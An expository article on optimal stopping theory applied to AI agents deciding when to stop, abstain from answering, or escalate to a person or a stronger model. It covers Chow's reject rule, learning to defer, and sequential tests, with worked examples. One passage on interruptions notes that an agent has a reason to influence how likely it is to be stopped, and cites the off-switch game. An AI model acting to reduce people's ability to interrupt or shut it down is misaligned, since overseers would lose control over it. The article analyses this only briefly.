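# Optimal stopping and the decision of an AI agent to halt, abstain or escalate

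## Stopping problems and the choices open to an agent

Optimal stopping is the part of probability theory that deals with when to end a process whose future is uncertain. Someone selling a house, for example, must take today's offer or wait for tomorrow's. *Knowing When to Stop* (Hill, 2009) adds the examples of a software company deciding when to quit debugging and ship, and a governor deciding when to stop watching a hurricane and start evacuating. In each case, waiting brings information but also has a downside.

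The subject began with gambling. In 1875 the English mathematician Arthur Cayley considered a lottery in which a player looks at each ticket drawn and either keeps it or draws again, up to a fixed number of draws, and he worked out how much the player can expect to win. During the Second World War Abraham Wald applied similar reasoning to the statistical problem of when to stop collecting data. Snell (1952), in *Applications of martingale system theorems*, then extended the theory beyond statistics to any process that someone can watch and end.

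An AI agent, a system that uses tools to do things such as run code or send messages, faces a stopping problem at every step of a task. It can continue, give up, decline, or hand the matter to a person. The mathematics of the house seller's problem also applies to the agent if each part of that problem has a clear counterpart in the agent's.

### The parts of a stopping problem

The textbook *Optimal Stopping and Applications* defines a stopping problem by a sequence of observations, whose joint probabilities the decision maker knows, and a payoff for stopping after each observation. In the house sale, the observations are the daily offers. If each day of waiting costs *c*, stopping on day *n* pays that day's offer minus *nc* when old offers lapse, and the largest offer so far minus *nc* when they stay open. The decision maker must choose a stopping rule, which is a rule for deciding whether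 to stop or continue based on the observations so far. The stopping time is the time at which the process ends under that rule.

A stopping rule can depend only on what has happened so far. "Sell at the first offer above 400,000" is a stopping rule, but "sell on the day of the year's best offer" is not, because nobody can recognise that day until the year is over. Similarly, an agent can follow the rule "stop after the third failed test" but not "stop just before the first serious mistake".

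Often the payoff is still unknown when the agent stops. For example, an agent that submits a software patch may never learn whether the patch works. The textbook handles this by replacing the unknown payoff with its expected value given the observations, which leaves every rule's average payoff unchanged. The assumption that the probabilities are known is harder to justify, because a real agent has only its own estimates, and a rule that is optimal for wrong estimates can perform badly.

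### Working backwards

The standard method is backward induction, which starts from the last possible step and works towards the present. Hill illustrates it with a die that a player may roll up to five times, stopping at any point and collecting as many gold coins as the last roll shows. With one roll left, the player must accept the result and expects 3.5 coins. With two rolls left, the player should keep a 4, 5 or 6, since each beats 3.5, and otherwise roll again. The two-roll game is therefore worth 4/6 + 5/6 + 6/6 + ½ × 3.5 = 4.25 coins. With three rolls left, only a 5 or a 6 beats 4.25. Working back to the first roll in the same way gives a value of a little over 5.1 coins for the full game. The player should accept a 4 on the fourth roll but not earlier.

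The general form is one recursion. Write Z(n) for the fallback value, which is the payoff for stopping at step n, and let T be the last step. Then

U(T) = Z(T)

U(n) = max { Z(n), E[ U(n+1) | observations up to step n ] }

The second term in the braces is the continuation value, which is what carrying on is worth on average if the decision maker chooses optimally at every later step, including when to stop. U(n) is the larger of the two terms, so it is the value of behaving optimally from step n onward. Mathematicians call the sequence U the Snell envelope. It never lies below Z, and it never rises on average from one step to the next, because U(n) already assumes the best choices at every later step. It is the lowest sequence with these two properties. The optimal rule is to stop the first time U(n) equals Z(n), that is, as soon as the fallback is worth at least as much as going on.

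Backward induction needs a last step to work back from. In Hill's example of a game without one, you toss a fair coin as many times as you like and, when you stop, collect the proportion of heads. When Hill wrote, mathematicians knew the optimal choice for some early tosses but not the complete rule. Agents usually avoid this difficulty because a limited budget of steps, time or money sets a last step.

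Even when a problem has a last step, there can be too many possible histories for the full calculation to be practical. A common shortcut is the one-stage look-ahead rule, which compares stopping now only with taking exactly one more step and then stopping. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a later chapter of the same textbook, shows that this rule is optimal when the problem is monotone, which roughly means that once the rule calls for stopping, it would also do so at every later stage. Many agent tasks are not monotone. For example, a coding task can look hopeless for several steps and then become manageable when the agent finds the right file.

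### The value of looking before deciding

Suppose an agent is partway through a task. Stopping now leaves a partial result worth 0.50, while finishing is worth 0.45 on present evidence. The next step, perhaps running a set of tests, will show that finishing is worth either 0.90 or nothing, with equal probability.

An agent that compares 0.45 with 0.50 will stop. But it does not have to commit itself yet. If it runs the tests first, it can finish in the good case and take the fallback in the bad one, which gives

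½ × 0.90 + ½ × 0.50 = 0.70.

Here 0.45 is the completion value, the payoff for carrying on to the end with no further chance to stop, and 0.70 is the continuation value. The best the agent could do by committing itself now is 0.50. The difference of 0.20 is the option value: what the agent gains from being able to decide later, once it knows more. It is also the most the agent should pay to look. If the tests cost 0.15 they are worth running, and if they cost 0.25 the agent should stop at once. (The gap between 0.70 and 0.45 is larger, but an agent that can already have 0.50 should not pay for that part.)

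It may seem odd that looking helps at all, because it does not make finishing any better on average. The mean of 0.90 and 0 is still 0.45. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, meets the same puzzle in a model of a small language model that may hand a half-written answer to a larger one. The small model's estimate of its own success has no expected drift, just as a share price may have none, and yet an option on the share is worth money. The gain comes from acting differently on good news and on bad. Shaikh calls a rule myopic if it compares handing over now only with finishing alone, and such a rule leaves the option value out. Economists had found the same omission in business decisions. *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, a 1982 working paper on irreversible projects, shows that the rule of investing whenever benefits exceed costs ignores what the firm gains by waiting. <br>

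*The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) uses option value to justify delay, because investing closes off the alternatives. The same reasoning favors one more step in the agent's case, since the agent can run the tests without closing off any alternatives.

That last condition matters because if the fallback shrinks while the agent looks, the value of looking becomes 0.45 plus half of whatever remains of the fallback, and looking stops being worthwhile once less than 0.10 remains. The option value also depends on how accurate the tests are. If they point to the right answer only 80% of the time, finishing after a good result is worth 0.72, looking is worth 0.61, and the option value drops from 0.20 to 0.11. Below about 56% accuracy, the option value is zero because finishing would be worth less than the fallback even after a good result, so the tests could not change the agent's decision.

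An agent can also face a stopping problem when deciding how long to think before it acts. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes rational metareasoning, a theory in which the value of each further computation is its expected improvement to the eventual decision, minus a penalty for thinking. When no computation has positive value, the agent stops deliberating and acts.

### The secretary problem and a better model

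The secretary problem, the most famous stopping problem, is a poor guide to an agent's choices. An employer interviews a known number of applicants in random order and must accept or reject each on the spot. *Who Solved the Secretary Problem?* (Ferguson, 1989) shows that if the employer passes over the first fraction *x* of a large pool and then takes the next applicant who is better than everyone so far, the chance of getting the very best is −*x* ln *x*. This is greatest at *x* = 1/e, so the employer should pass over about the first 37% and will succeed about 37% of the time. The result depends on assumptions that rarely hold for an agent. The employer cannot recall a rejected applicant, sees only how applicants rank against each other, and counts anything short of the very best as worthless. An agent that drafts three versions of a program can keep all three, can test how good each one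 is, and loses little by choosing the second best. If the employer could see actual values from a known distribution, with the other assumptions unchanged, the chance of success would rise to about 58%.

Pandora's box, a problem the economist Martin Weitzman solved in the 1970s, is a closer fit. The decision maker pays to open boxes containing random prizes and may stop at any time and take the best prize found so far. If the boxes are identical, the optimal rule is to keep opening them until a prize reaches a cut-off value, set so that the expected excess of a new prize over the cut-off equals the cost of opening a box. The worked example above is a single box of this kind. With 0.50 in hand, the expected excess is ½ × (0.90 − 0.50), again 0.20.

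*Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) applies optimal stopping to language models that write several candidate answers and keep the best. The method learns the cut-off for stopping as it generates candidates. It matched the results of drawing a fixed number of candidates while using 15–35% fewer on average. A second model scored the answers, so the saving is meaningful only to the extent that those scores reflect answer quality.

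### Four ways for an agent's activity to end

Apart from finishing the task, an agent's activity can end in four ways.

| Ending | What happens | Who decides | What it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | The agent ends the task and takes no further action | The agent | The value of the work as it stands |
| Abstain | The agent declines a particular answer or action and says so | The agent | No gain from success and no loss from error, less any cost of leaving the request unmet |
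| Escalate | The agent passes the decision to a person or a more capable system | The agent decides to hand over; the recipient decides what follows | The expected result of the recipient's decision, less fees and delay |
| Interruption | Someone outside stops or overrides the agent | A person or an outside control | Whatever the work is worth at a moment the agent did not pick |

Halting ends the whole task, while an agent that abstains from one payment may still complete the rest of an order. An agent may also need to abstain partway through a task. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, includes legitimate tasks that become infeasible, unjustified or harmful only after work has begun. The next section derives thresholds for how sure an agent should be before it answers at all.

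Escalation has the least obvious payoff because the recipient can also be wrong. In Shaikh's model, handing over to a stronger model costs a fixed fee plus that model's chance of error multiplied by the loss from an error. When the recipient is a person, delay matters too. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) separates a fee for submitting the question, a fee when the answer arrives, and the cost of the delay in between. In that model, the agent may keep searching for the answer itself while the question is pending, so escalating a decision does not necessarily end the agent's work.

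Some researchers count running out of budget as a fifth ending. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark for multi-step search that records it separately from a deliberate halt. In the recursion, however, a budget the agent knows about sets the last step T, and a good rule allows for it from the beginning.

Unlike a stopping time, which depends only on what the agent has observed, the time of an interruption depends on what somebody else knows and wants. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports why both kinds of stop occurred in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. The agent most often stopped itself to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of such stops). It also stopped to request missing credentials or access (12%) and to get approval before acting (11%).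 Users interrupted in about 5% of turns when new to the product and about 9% when experienced. Their most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), but some wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%). Claude sorted these reasons into groups, so the percentages are rough. No rule that used only the agent's own observations could have timed a stop to match a change in requirements that the user had not yet mentioned.

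An agent can nevertheless allow for interruptions it does not choose. Suppose that in the worked example someone may stop the agent before the tests finish, with probability *h*. If the interruption leaves the agent with the same 0.50 it would get by stopping, looking first remains the better choice whenever *h* is below 100%. If the interruption is worth nothing, looking first is worth 0.70 × (1 − *h*), and the agent does better to stop at once when *h* exceeds about 29%. The payoff from an interruption therefore affects what the agent does beforehand. It also gives the agent a reason to influence *h* where it can. The off-switch game, a model in which an agent may let a person decide whether to switch it off, examines when the agent gains by leaving that decision to the person.

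## Abstaining and deferring on a single decision

In the simplest stopping problem, an agent must either answer or decline a single question. No further evidence will arrive, so waiting has no option value, and the agent only has to compare the value of answering with that of declining. The engineer C. K. Chow made this comparison for machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, derived the reading machine with the lowest expected loss when the print may be worn or smudged. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described how a machine's error rate depends on how many characters it declines to identify.

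### Chow's rule

Suppose an error costs *L*, a correct answer costs nothing, and abstaining costs *c* whatever the question. Let *p* be the probability that the agent's best answer is right. Answering then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*L*, and the agent should abstain when this is more than *c*, which means when

*p* < 1 − *c*/*L*.

The threshold for answering depends only on how bad an error is relative to abstaining. If an error is 4 times as bad as abstaining, the agent should answer only when it is at least 75% likely to be right. If an error is 50 times as bad, the threshold is 98%. On a yes-or-no question, the more likely answer has at least a 50% chance of being right, so the agent should never abstain if abstaining is more than half as bad as an error.

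For yes-or-no questions, the rule often appears with two cut-offs. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets *L* to 1 and applies the cut-offs *c* and 1 − *c* to the probability that the answer is yes. With *c* = 0.2, the agent answers yes above 0.8, answers no below 0.2, and abstains in between. The two cut-offs amount to a single 80% threshold on confidence, since a 20% probability of "yes" is an 80% probability of "no". The agent does not need an exact probability, because 0.88 and 0.96 both lead it to answer yes.

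A threshold on *p* is enough only if every error costs the same. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) state the general rule that a classifier should give the answer with the lowest expected cost, unless abstaining would cost less. Suppose an agent screens payments. Approving a fraudulent payment costs 100, declining a genuine one costs 10, and leaving the payment undecided costs 5. The agent should approve when the chance of fraud is below 5%, decline when it is above 50%, and otherwise abstain. An agent that is 92% sure a payment is genuine should abstain, because approving has an expected cost of 8. But if it is only 60% sure that a payment is fraudulent, it should decline, because the expected cost of doing so is 4.

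Chow's rule also assumes that the agent has the true probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each possible answer and reports better results with this method on remote-sensing images. Separate thresholds make sense if a model is overconfident about some kinds of answer and not others.

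How much a mistaken probability matters depends on the stakes. Suppose an agent puts its chance of being right at 98% when the true figure is 90%. If an error is 4 times as bad as abstaining, the agent should answer at either figure. If an error is 50 times as bad, the agent estimates that answering has about the same expected loss as abstaining, when the true expected loss from answering is five times as high.

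### Coverage and selective risk

It can be hard to say how bad an abstention is compared with an error. A hospital may have a good idea of how many wrong diagnoses it can tolerate but not know how many undiagnosed scans equal one error. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, instead describe a system by two quantities. Coverage is the share of cases it answers. Selective risk is its average loss on those cases, which is its error rate if every error counts as 1.

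Suppose an agent receives 1,000 questions. It has a 99% chance of being right on each of 500 questions, 90% on each of another 300 and 60% on each of the remaining 200. The table gives the expected results for three thresholds, with each abstention counted as a loss of 1.

| The agent answers when *p* is | Coverage | Selective risk | Total cost if *L* = 4 | Total cost if *L* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
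| Anything | 100% | 11.5% | 460 | 5,750 |
| At least 0.75 | 80% | 4.4% | 340 | 1,950 |
| At least 0.98 | 50% | 1.0% | 520 | 750 |

Raising the threshold removes the least certain answers, so both coverage and selective risk fall. Neither number means much alone, since an agent can get a very low error rate by answering almost nothing. Chow's rule gives the threshold with the lowest total loss, which is 0.75 when *L* is 4 and 0.98 when *L* is 50.

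El-Yaniv and Wiener draw the trade-off between errors and coverage (the share of cases answered) as a curve. At one end the system answers every case with as few errors as it can. At the other end it makes no errors, which it could always achieve by answering nothing, so the question is how many cases it can still answer. They study this for problems without noise, where some rule from a known set labels every case correctly. Their learner keeps every rule that fits its training examples and answers only when all of these rules agree. Its answers cannot be wrong, because the correct rule is always among those it keeps.

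If the set of rules is finite, the guaranteed limit on the share of cases the learner rejects shrinks in proportion to one over the number of training examples, but if the set is infinite, the guarantee can disappear. For classifiers that separate two classes with a straight boundary, El-Yaniv and Wiener construct cases in which any learner that ensures zero error must reject everything. Zero error is even harder to ensure on most of an agent's tasks because they are noisy, meaning that two requests can look identical but need different answers.

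An operator might want the most coverage possible without exceeding some selective risk, or the lowest selective risk at some minimum coverage. Franc and colleagues prove that the best rule for either goal has the same form as Chow's. The system gives its best answer when the expected loss is below a cut-off, abstains when it is above, and may have to choose between the two at random when it is equal.

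The cut-off is usually not the same number as the risk limit. If the operator of the agent in the table allows a selective risk of 2%, the agent can answer all 500 of its safest questions and about 63 of the 300 on which it has a 10% chance of error. The limit applies to the average, so the very safe answers make room for some fairly risky ones. An operator who objects to any single answer with a 10% chance of error needs a threshold on *p* instead. (Guaranteeing the average on future cases takes further statistical work.)

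A minimum coverage makes sense when a person has to handle the cases on which the system abstains. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) notes that the bottleneck may be how fast those cases can be processed, and that Chow had already solved this version of the problem in 1957. But selective risk covers only the cases the system decides, so it can improve while the combined error rate of system and person gets worse.

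### Deferring to a person

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, include the person's errors in the objective and call this learning to defer. In their example, a model detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but performs badly on its unpigmented form. Under Chow's rule the model would pass such cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer.

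Let *q* be the probability that the person would decide this particular case correctly, and let *a* be the cost of asking. Keeping the case has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*L*, as before. Passing it on costs *a* + (1 − *q*)*L*. The agent should therefore defer when

*p* < *q* − *a*/*L*.

Shaikh reaches the same threshold for the last step of a longer task. If asking is free, the rule is to let whoever is more likely to be right decide. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove this version of the rule for any number of possible answers, and *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) still starts from it.

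An agent can be more confident about a decision it should defer than about one it should make itself. Suppose an agent checks expense claims, with a loss of 1 for an error and 0.05 for asking a manager. One claim rests on a faded receipt that neither can read fully, which the agent judges correctly with probability 0.55 and the manager with probability 0.50. Another claim is for an unusual client dinner, which the agent judges correctly with probability 0.80 and the manager with probability 0.95.

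The agent should keep the receipt, since its expected loss is 0.45 if it keeps it and 0.55 if it hands it over. It should hand over the dinner, where the expected loss is 0.20 for keeping and 0.10 for handing over. The total expected loss is then 0.55. No threshold on the agent's confidence can produce this result, because any threshold high enough to hand over the dinner also hands over the receipt. Keeping both claims or handing over both gives a total of 0.65. A threshold of 0.7 makes the wrong choice on both, handing over the receipt and keeping the dinner, for a total of 0.75.

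A person should sometimes take cases that the model does not find hard. Boominathan, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes*, trained models to choose antibiotics for urinary tract infections. Laboratory results later showed which drugs would have worked for each patient, so the researchers could score the models and the doctors on the same cases. The learned policies did better than the doctors overall, both at choosing effective drugs and at avoiding broad-spectrum ones, whose overuse breeds resistance. The researchers could still set their method to defer to doctors on simple cases, where doctors typically do well.

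Some recent work on language models leaves *q* out by assuming that the person is always right. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) defines the correct answer as the one the human prefers, so the threshold becomes 1 minus the ratio of the cost of the human's labour to the cost of an error, which is Chow's formula again. The assumption is reasonable when the question is what a user wants, but much less so when it is whether a diagnosis is correct.

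*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) similarly assumes that human reviewers in content moderation catch every model error that reaches them. It sets the cost of a review at about 0.64 of the cost of an error, which implies trusting the model whenever it is more than 36% likely to be right. If reviewers were right only 90% of the time, this threshold would drop to 26%.

Madras and colleagues tested learning to defer with three simulated decision makers: one that was accurate but ignored fairness, one that was strongly biased, and one that was more accurate for some groups than others. Models that could defer made the whole system more accurate or fairer, even when the decision maker was biased or inconsistent. This is evidence that the method can exploit patterns in a decision maker's errors, though real people may be less regular than the simulations. Madras and colleagues cite research suggesting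 that decision makers share common tendencies, in which case a model trained on some people's decisions could work with others.

### Training the model and the deferral rule together

One way to build a deferring system is to train a model as usual, separately estimate how often the person is right on each kind of case, and defer when the person is more likely than the model to be right. With unlimited data and a model that can represent any pattern, this method leads to the optimal rule. Mozannar and Sontag show how it can fail when the model can represent only some patterns.

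In their example, the cases fall into two groups, and the person classifies the larger group perfectly, partly by using information the model lacks. The model can draw only one straight boundary, and no such boundary works for both groups. Training the model alone to minimise its average error will probably produce a compromise that suits neither group. Training it together with the deferral rule lets it concentrate on the smaller group, which it can classify well, and leave the larger group to the person.

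Joint training needs a loss for the whole system. Write *r* = 1 if the rule defers a case and *r* = 0 if the model keeps it. Leaving out the cost of asking, the loss on that case is

(1 − *r*) × [model wrong] + *r* × [person wrong],

where each bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if it is false. This is exactly the quantity to reduce, but it is very hard to reduce directly. Neural networks learn through small adjustments to their parameters in whatever direction lowers the loss. A small adjustment usually changes none of the decisions, so this loss stays flat and gives no direction, and then it jumps when a decision flips. Developers therefore minimise a smoother substitute, which *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes as a proxy for the target loss.

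Madras and colleagues replace the yes-or-no choice to defer with a probability of deferring, so that the expected loss changes gradually. Mozannar and Sontag treat deferral as one more possible answer. Their network gives every answer, including "defer", a positive share *s*, and the shares add up to 1. The substitute loss is

−log *s*(correct answer) − [person right] × log *s*(defer).

When the person gets a training case wrong, only the first term remains and the network learns the correct answer as usual. When the person gets it right, a larger share for "defer" also lowers the loss. On a case where the best answer is right with probability *p* and the person with probability *q*, the loss is lowest when the best answer's share is *p*/(1 + *q*) and the share for "defer" is *q*/(1 + *q*). "Defer" therefore has the larger share exactly when *q* is greater than *p*. For the client dinner,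 the shares are about 0.41 and 0.49, so the network defers. Mozannar and Sontag also give a more general loss that can include the cost of asking.

They prove that their substitute is consistent, meaning the function that minimises it also makes the best decisions under the original loss. The proof allows the network to be any function, but real networks are more restricted. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, reports a later finding by Mozannar and other researchers that this substitute lacks a property called realizable consistency. Roughly, minimising the substitute can miss a perfect solution even if the restricted set of models contains one. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) addresses losses with both properties.

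The practical objections are probably more serious. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) point out in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* that learning to defer requires the person's answer on every training case. In their example of online fraud detection, analysts see perhaps 5% of purchases. Those are the difficult ones, so they are an unreliable basis for inferring how the analysts would judge the rest. The correct answer can also be missing, since nobody finds out whether a declined purchase was fraudulent.

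Leitão and colleagues also see a drawback in the specialisation that joint training is meant to produce. A model that has learned to ignore the cases it defers can't give analysts a useful second opinion on those cases or take over if the analysts are away.

A developer can avoid that problem by keeping the model fixed and adding only a deferral rule. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) gives the optimal rule for this setting, which is to defer when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by more than the penalty for asking. This seems more realistic for most agents built on large language models, because their developers often can't retrain the model. The rule still requires an estimate of how well the expert would do on each case.

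### Choosing between acting, abstaining and escalating

An agent that can both abstain and escalate has three expected costs to compare:

- acting costs (1 − *p*)*L*
- abstaining costs *c*
- escalating costs *a* + (1 − *q*)*L*

Suppose that *L*, *c*, *a* and *q* are the same in every case and only the agent's confidence *p* varies. Abstaining and escalating then both have a constant cost, so the same option always has the lower cost. The agent needs only one confidence threshold, below which it always takes that option. Madras and colleagues prove a closely related result, that learning to defer reduces to learning when to reject if the person's loss is constant. Conversely, Mao treats abstention as deferral to a single expert with a constant cost.

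In the next table, *L* = 1, *c* = 0.30 and *a* = 0.10, and only the person's accuracy varies. The questions are open-ended, so the agent's confidence can fall below one half.

| Person's chance of being right | Cost of escalating | Best rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 in every case | 0.15 | Escalate below 0.85, otherwise act |
| 0.75 in every case | 0.35 | Abstain below 0.70, otherwise act |
| Rises with the agent's confidence: 0.5 + 0.5*p* | 0.60 − 0.5*p* | Abstain below 0.60, escalate from 0.60 to 0.80, act above 0.80 |
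| Falls as the agent's confidence rises: 1 − 0.5*p* | 0.10 + 0.5*p* | Escalate below 0.40, abstain from 0.40 to 0.70, act above 0.70 |

Engineers often recommend the pattern in the third row for every system. tianpan.co's *Abstain or Escalate* (2026) advises answering when confidence is high, sending the case to a reviewer when it is moderate, and declining when it is low. It contrasts a query at 0.65 confidence, which a five-minute review would fix, with one at 0.4, which no amount of reviewer time would help. The advice is correct if reviewers fail on the queries where the model is least confident, but the post gives no evidence that they do. If reviewers are equally good at both queries, the lower threshold has no purpose.

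The post also says that researchers have argued for split thresholds since the 1970s, and cites the distinction between inputs that fall between known classes and inputs that are unlike anything in the training data. That distinction is not a precedent for split thresholds, because telling these two reasons for uncertainty apart takes two measurements, not a second cut-off on a single confidence score. The yes-or-no form of Chow's rule has two cut-offs, but it is not a precedent either, because the agent does the same thing everywhere between them.

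Cases that fit the last row of the table are easy to find. Suppose a user has four colleagues named Maria and asks an agent to send one of them a message. The agent may have only a 25% chance of picking the right one, while the user knows the answer. The expected loss is 0.75 for acting, 0.30 for abstaining and 0.10 for escalating, so the agent should escalate. Now suppose the user asks whether tomorrow's flight will leave on time, and the agent and user would each be right 60% of the time. The expected loss is 0.40 for acting, 0.30 for abstaining and 0.50 for escalating, so the agent should abstain. The agent should therefore escalate the question on which it is less confident, which is the reverse of the usual advice.

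The usual order has better support when an agent defers to another model. In *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025) studied chains in which a small language model can answer, pass the question to a larger model, or abstain. Small and large models tend to fail on the same questions, so very low confidence in the small model suggests that the larger one will not help. Early abstention reduced a combined measure of errors, running costs and abstentions by an average of 2.2% over six benchmarks, compared with chains in which only the last model could abstain. Abstentions rose by 4.1%, while costs fell by 13.0% and errors by 5.0%.

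This gain is modest and not uniform. For one pair of models on school mathematics problems, the combined measure got worse by about 12%. An extra threshold should never hurt on the data used to set it, because the developer can always set it to zero. The likely cause is that about 300 training examples were too few to place the threshold well. Zellinger and colleagues also required the abstention threshold to lie below the deferral threshold, so they did not test the opposite order. Their result also depends on the two models having similar weaknesses, and a person with information the agent lacks may have quite different ones.

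A developer can find out which row of the table applies by measuring how often reviewers are right at each level of the agent's confidence. tianpan.co suggests tracking how often a reviewer improves on the model's draft, which is useful but covers only the cases the system escalated. To learn whether reviewers could have helped with the cases the system declined, the developer would have to send them a random sample of those cases.

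The cost of asking can vary even if the person's accuracy does not. Suppose the reviewer in the first row, who is right 95% of the time, takes until morning to reply to questions sent at night, and this wait raises the cost of asking from 0.10 to 0.30. A long queue during the day would have a similar effect. Escalating at night then costs 0.35, so the agent should abstain at night when its confidence is below 0.70, and escalate during the day when its confidence is below 0.85. It uses both options, but chooses between them by the time of day rather than by its confidence.

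Higher stakes can also change the choice. If an error costs 10 instead of 1 and abstaining still costs 0.30, escalating to the same reviewer in the daytime costs 0.10 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.60. The reviewer's 5% error rate now makes escalating worse than abstaining, so the agent should abstain unless it is at least 97% likely to be right.

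## Stopping partway through a task

During a long task, an agent gets new evidence after every step and can reconsider whether to continue. A failed test or an impatient reply from a customer lowers the estimated chance of success, and a passed test raises it. The agent has to combine this evidence into one estimate and decide how low that estimate must fall before it stops.

### Wald's test and change detection

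Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test keeps sampling until the evidence leaves an interval. Suppose an agent has chosen an approach to a coding problem, and the approach is either sound or flawed. Each check it runs passes 80% of the time if the approach is sound and 40% of the time if it is flawed. The test works as follows:

1. Start with a ratio of 1.
2. After each check, multiply the ratio by the probability of that result under a sound approach, divided by its probability under a flawed one. Here a pass multiplies the ratio by 2 and a failure divides it by 3.
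3. Keep the approach if the ratio reaches an upper limit, abandon it if the ratio reaches a lower limit, and otherwise run another check.

Limits of 19 and 1/19 keep both kinds of error to about 5%. Five passes in a row are then enough to keep the approach, and three failures in a row are enough to abandon it. A test with a fixed number of checks needs 17 to get both error rates below 5%, while the sequential test needs about half as many on average. In 1948 Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no test with equally low error rates needs fewer observations on average than the sequential test.

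Wald's test assumes that the approach was sound or flawed from the start. But an agent can also begin well and go wrong later, for example by editing the wrong file. The Soviet mathematician Albert Shiryaev solved this version, known as change detection, in the early 1960s. Each step carries a small known chance *h* that something goes wrong, and the evidence looks different from then on. The algorithm tracks *p*, the probability that the mistake has already happened:

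1. Start with *p* = 0.
2. Before each new result, raise *p* to *p* + (1 − *p*)*h*, to allow for a fresh mistake.
3. Update *p* on the result by Bayes' rule.
4. Stop when *p* reaches a threshold.

If the chance of a mistake at each step, *h*, is 2%, and checks fail 5% of the time before a mistake and 50% of the time after one, a single failure raises *p*, the probability that a mistake has already happened, from 0 to 17%. A second failure raises it to 70% and a third to 96%. If the agent passes the second check instead, *p* falls to 11%. Stopping at a lower threshold for *p* catches mistakes sooner but also stops more runs that have no mistake. Shiryaev proved that a constant threshold is optimal when every false alarm is equally bad, every step of delay after the mistake adds the same harm, and there is no deadline.

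### Handing over a half-written answer

Shaikh considers a small language model that writes an answer in *T* steps and can hand over to a larger model at any step. This is close to Wald's problem with an added deadline and a penalty for each step. Wald's test has an upper and a lower limit, but this agent can use only the lower one, where it hands over, because it cannot submit an unfinished answer.

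The agent tracks *b*, its probability that the finished answer will be correct. Each step produces a signal, such as how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words. High uncertainty about the next word does not amount to failure, so the developer first has to learn from marked answers how often each signal occurs in right and wrong ones. The agent then updates its log-odds, log(*b*/(1 − *b*)), after every step:

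new log-odds = old log-odds + log [ P(signal | answer will be right) / P(signal | answer will be wrong) ]

For example, a 60% belief that an answer is right means odds of 1.5 to 1. A signal that is twice as common in wrong answers as in right ones halves the odds to 0.75 to 1, which is a belief of 43%.

There are three costs: κ for each step, γ for handing over, and *L* for a wrong final answer. The larger model is right with probability *q*. At step *t*, handing over costs γ + (1 − *q*)*L*, and finishing alone costs (*T* − *t*)κ + (1 − *b*)*L*. An agent that compares only these two should hand over when

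*b* < *q* − γ/*L* + (*T* − *t*)κ/*L*.

This is the myopic, or short-sighted, rule. Its threshold is the one for a single decision plus a term for the cost of writing the rest of the answer. The optimal rule comes from the same kind of recursion as the die game, written with costs, so that the agent takes the smaller term:

V(*T*) = min { γ + (1 − *q*)*L*, (1 − *b*)*L* }

V(*t*) = min { γ + (1 − *q*)*L*, κ + E[V(*t*+1) | *b*] }

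Shaikh proves that the optimal rule is also a threshold on the agent's belief *b*. The loss from handing over is the same at every belief, while the expected loss from continuing never rises with *b*, because a higher belief now makes higher beliefs later more likely. So if continuing is better at one belief, it is also better at every higher belief.

The threshold changes as the answer gets longer, for two reasons. Fewer steps remain, so finishing takes less computation, which lowers the threshold. Waiting also becomes less useful because less evidence is still to come, and this raises the threshold. Either effect can be larger, and Shaikh withdrew an earlier claim that the threshold always rises.

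In a simulation with 40,000 questions and 40 steps per answer, the small model was right 60% of the time and the large one 90%. The penalty was 1 for an error, 0.15 for handing over and 0.002 for each step. Because the penalty per step was so small, waiting was usually better, so the optimal threshold stayed low, rising slowly from 0.02 to 0.08. It then jumped to 0.75 at the last step, when no more evidence could arrive. The short-sighted threshold started at 0.828, above the agent's starting belief of 0.60, so the short-sighted rule handed over 62% of the questions after a single token (a word or part of a word).

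If each step costs 0.02 instead, writing the whole answer costs 0.80, far more than handing over. The optimal threshold is then close to 1 for the first 20 steps, and the agent should hand over at once.

The table gives results for the cheaper steps. Running cost covers only steps and handovers, so the last column adds the cost of wrong answers.

| Rule | Correct | Running cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
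| Small model only | 60.1% | 0.080 | 0.479 |
| Large model only | 90.1% | 0.150 | 0.249 |
| Short-sighted threshold | 93.4% | 0.129 | 0.195 |
| Write the whole answer, then decide (tuned) | 95.9% | 0.140 | 0.181 |
| Constant threshold (tuned) | 95.8% | 0.111 | 0.153 |
| Optimal stopping | 96.0% | 0.111 | 0.151 |

The short-sighted rule did worse than waiting until the end to decide, so an agent whose rule ignores option value may do better without stopping early. The optimal rule barely beat a well-chosen constant threshold. Its practical advantage here is that it needs no tuning, and a developer can recompute it without new data when prices change.

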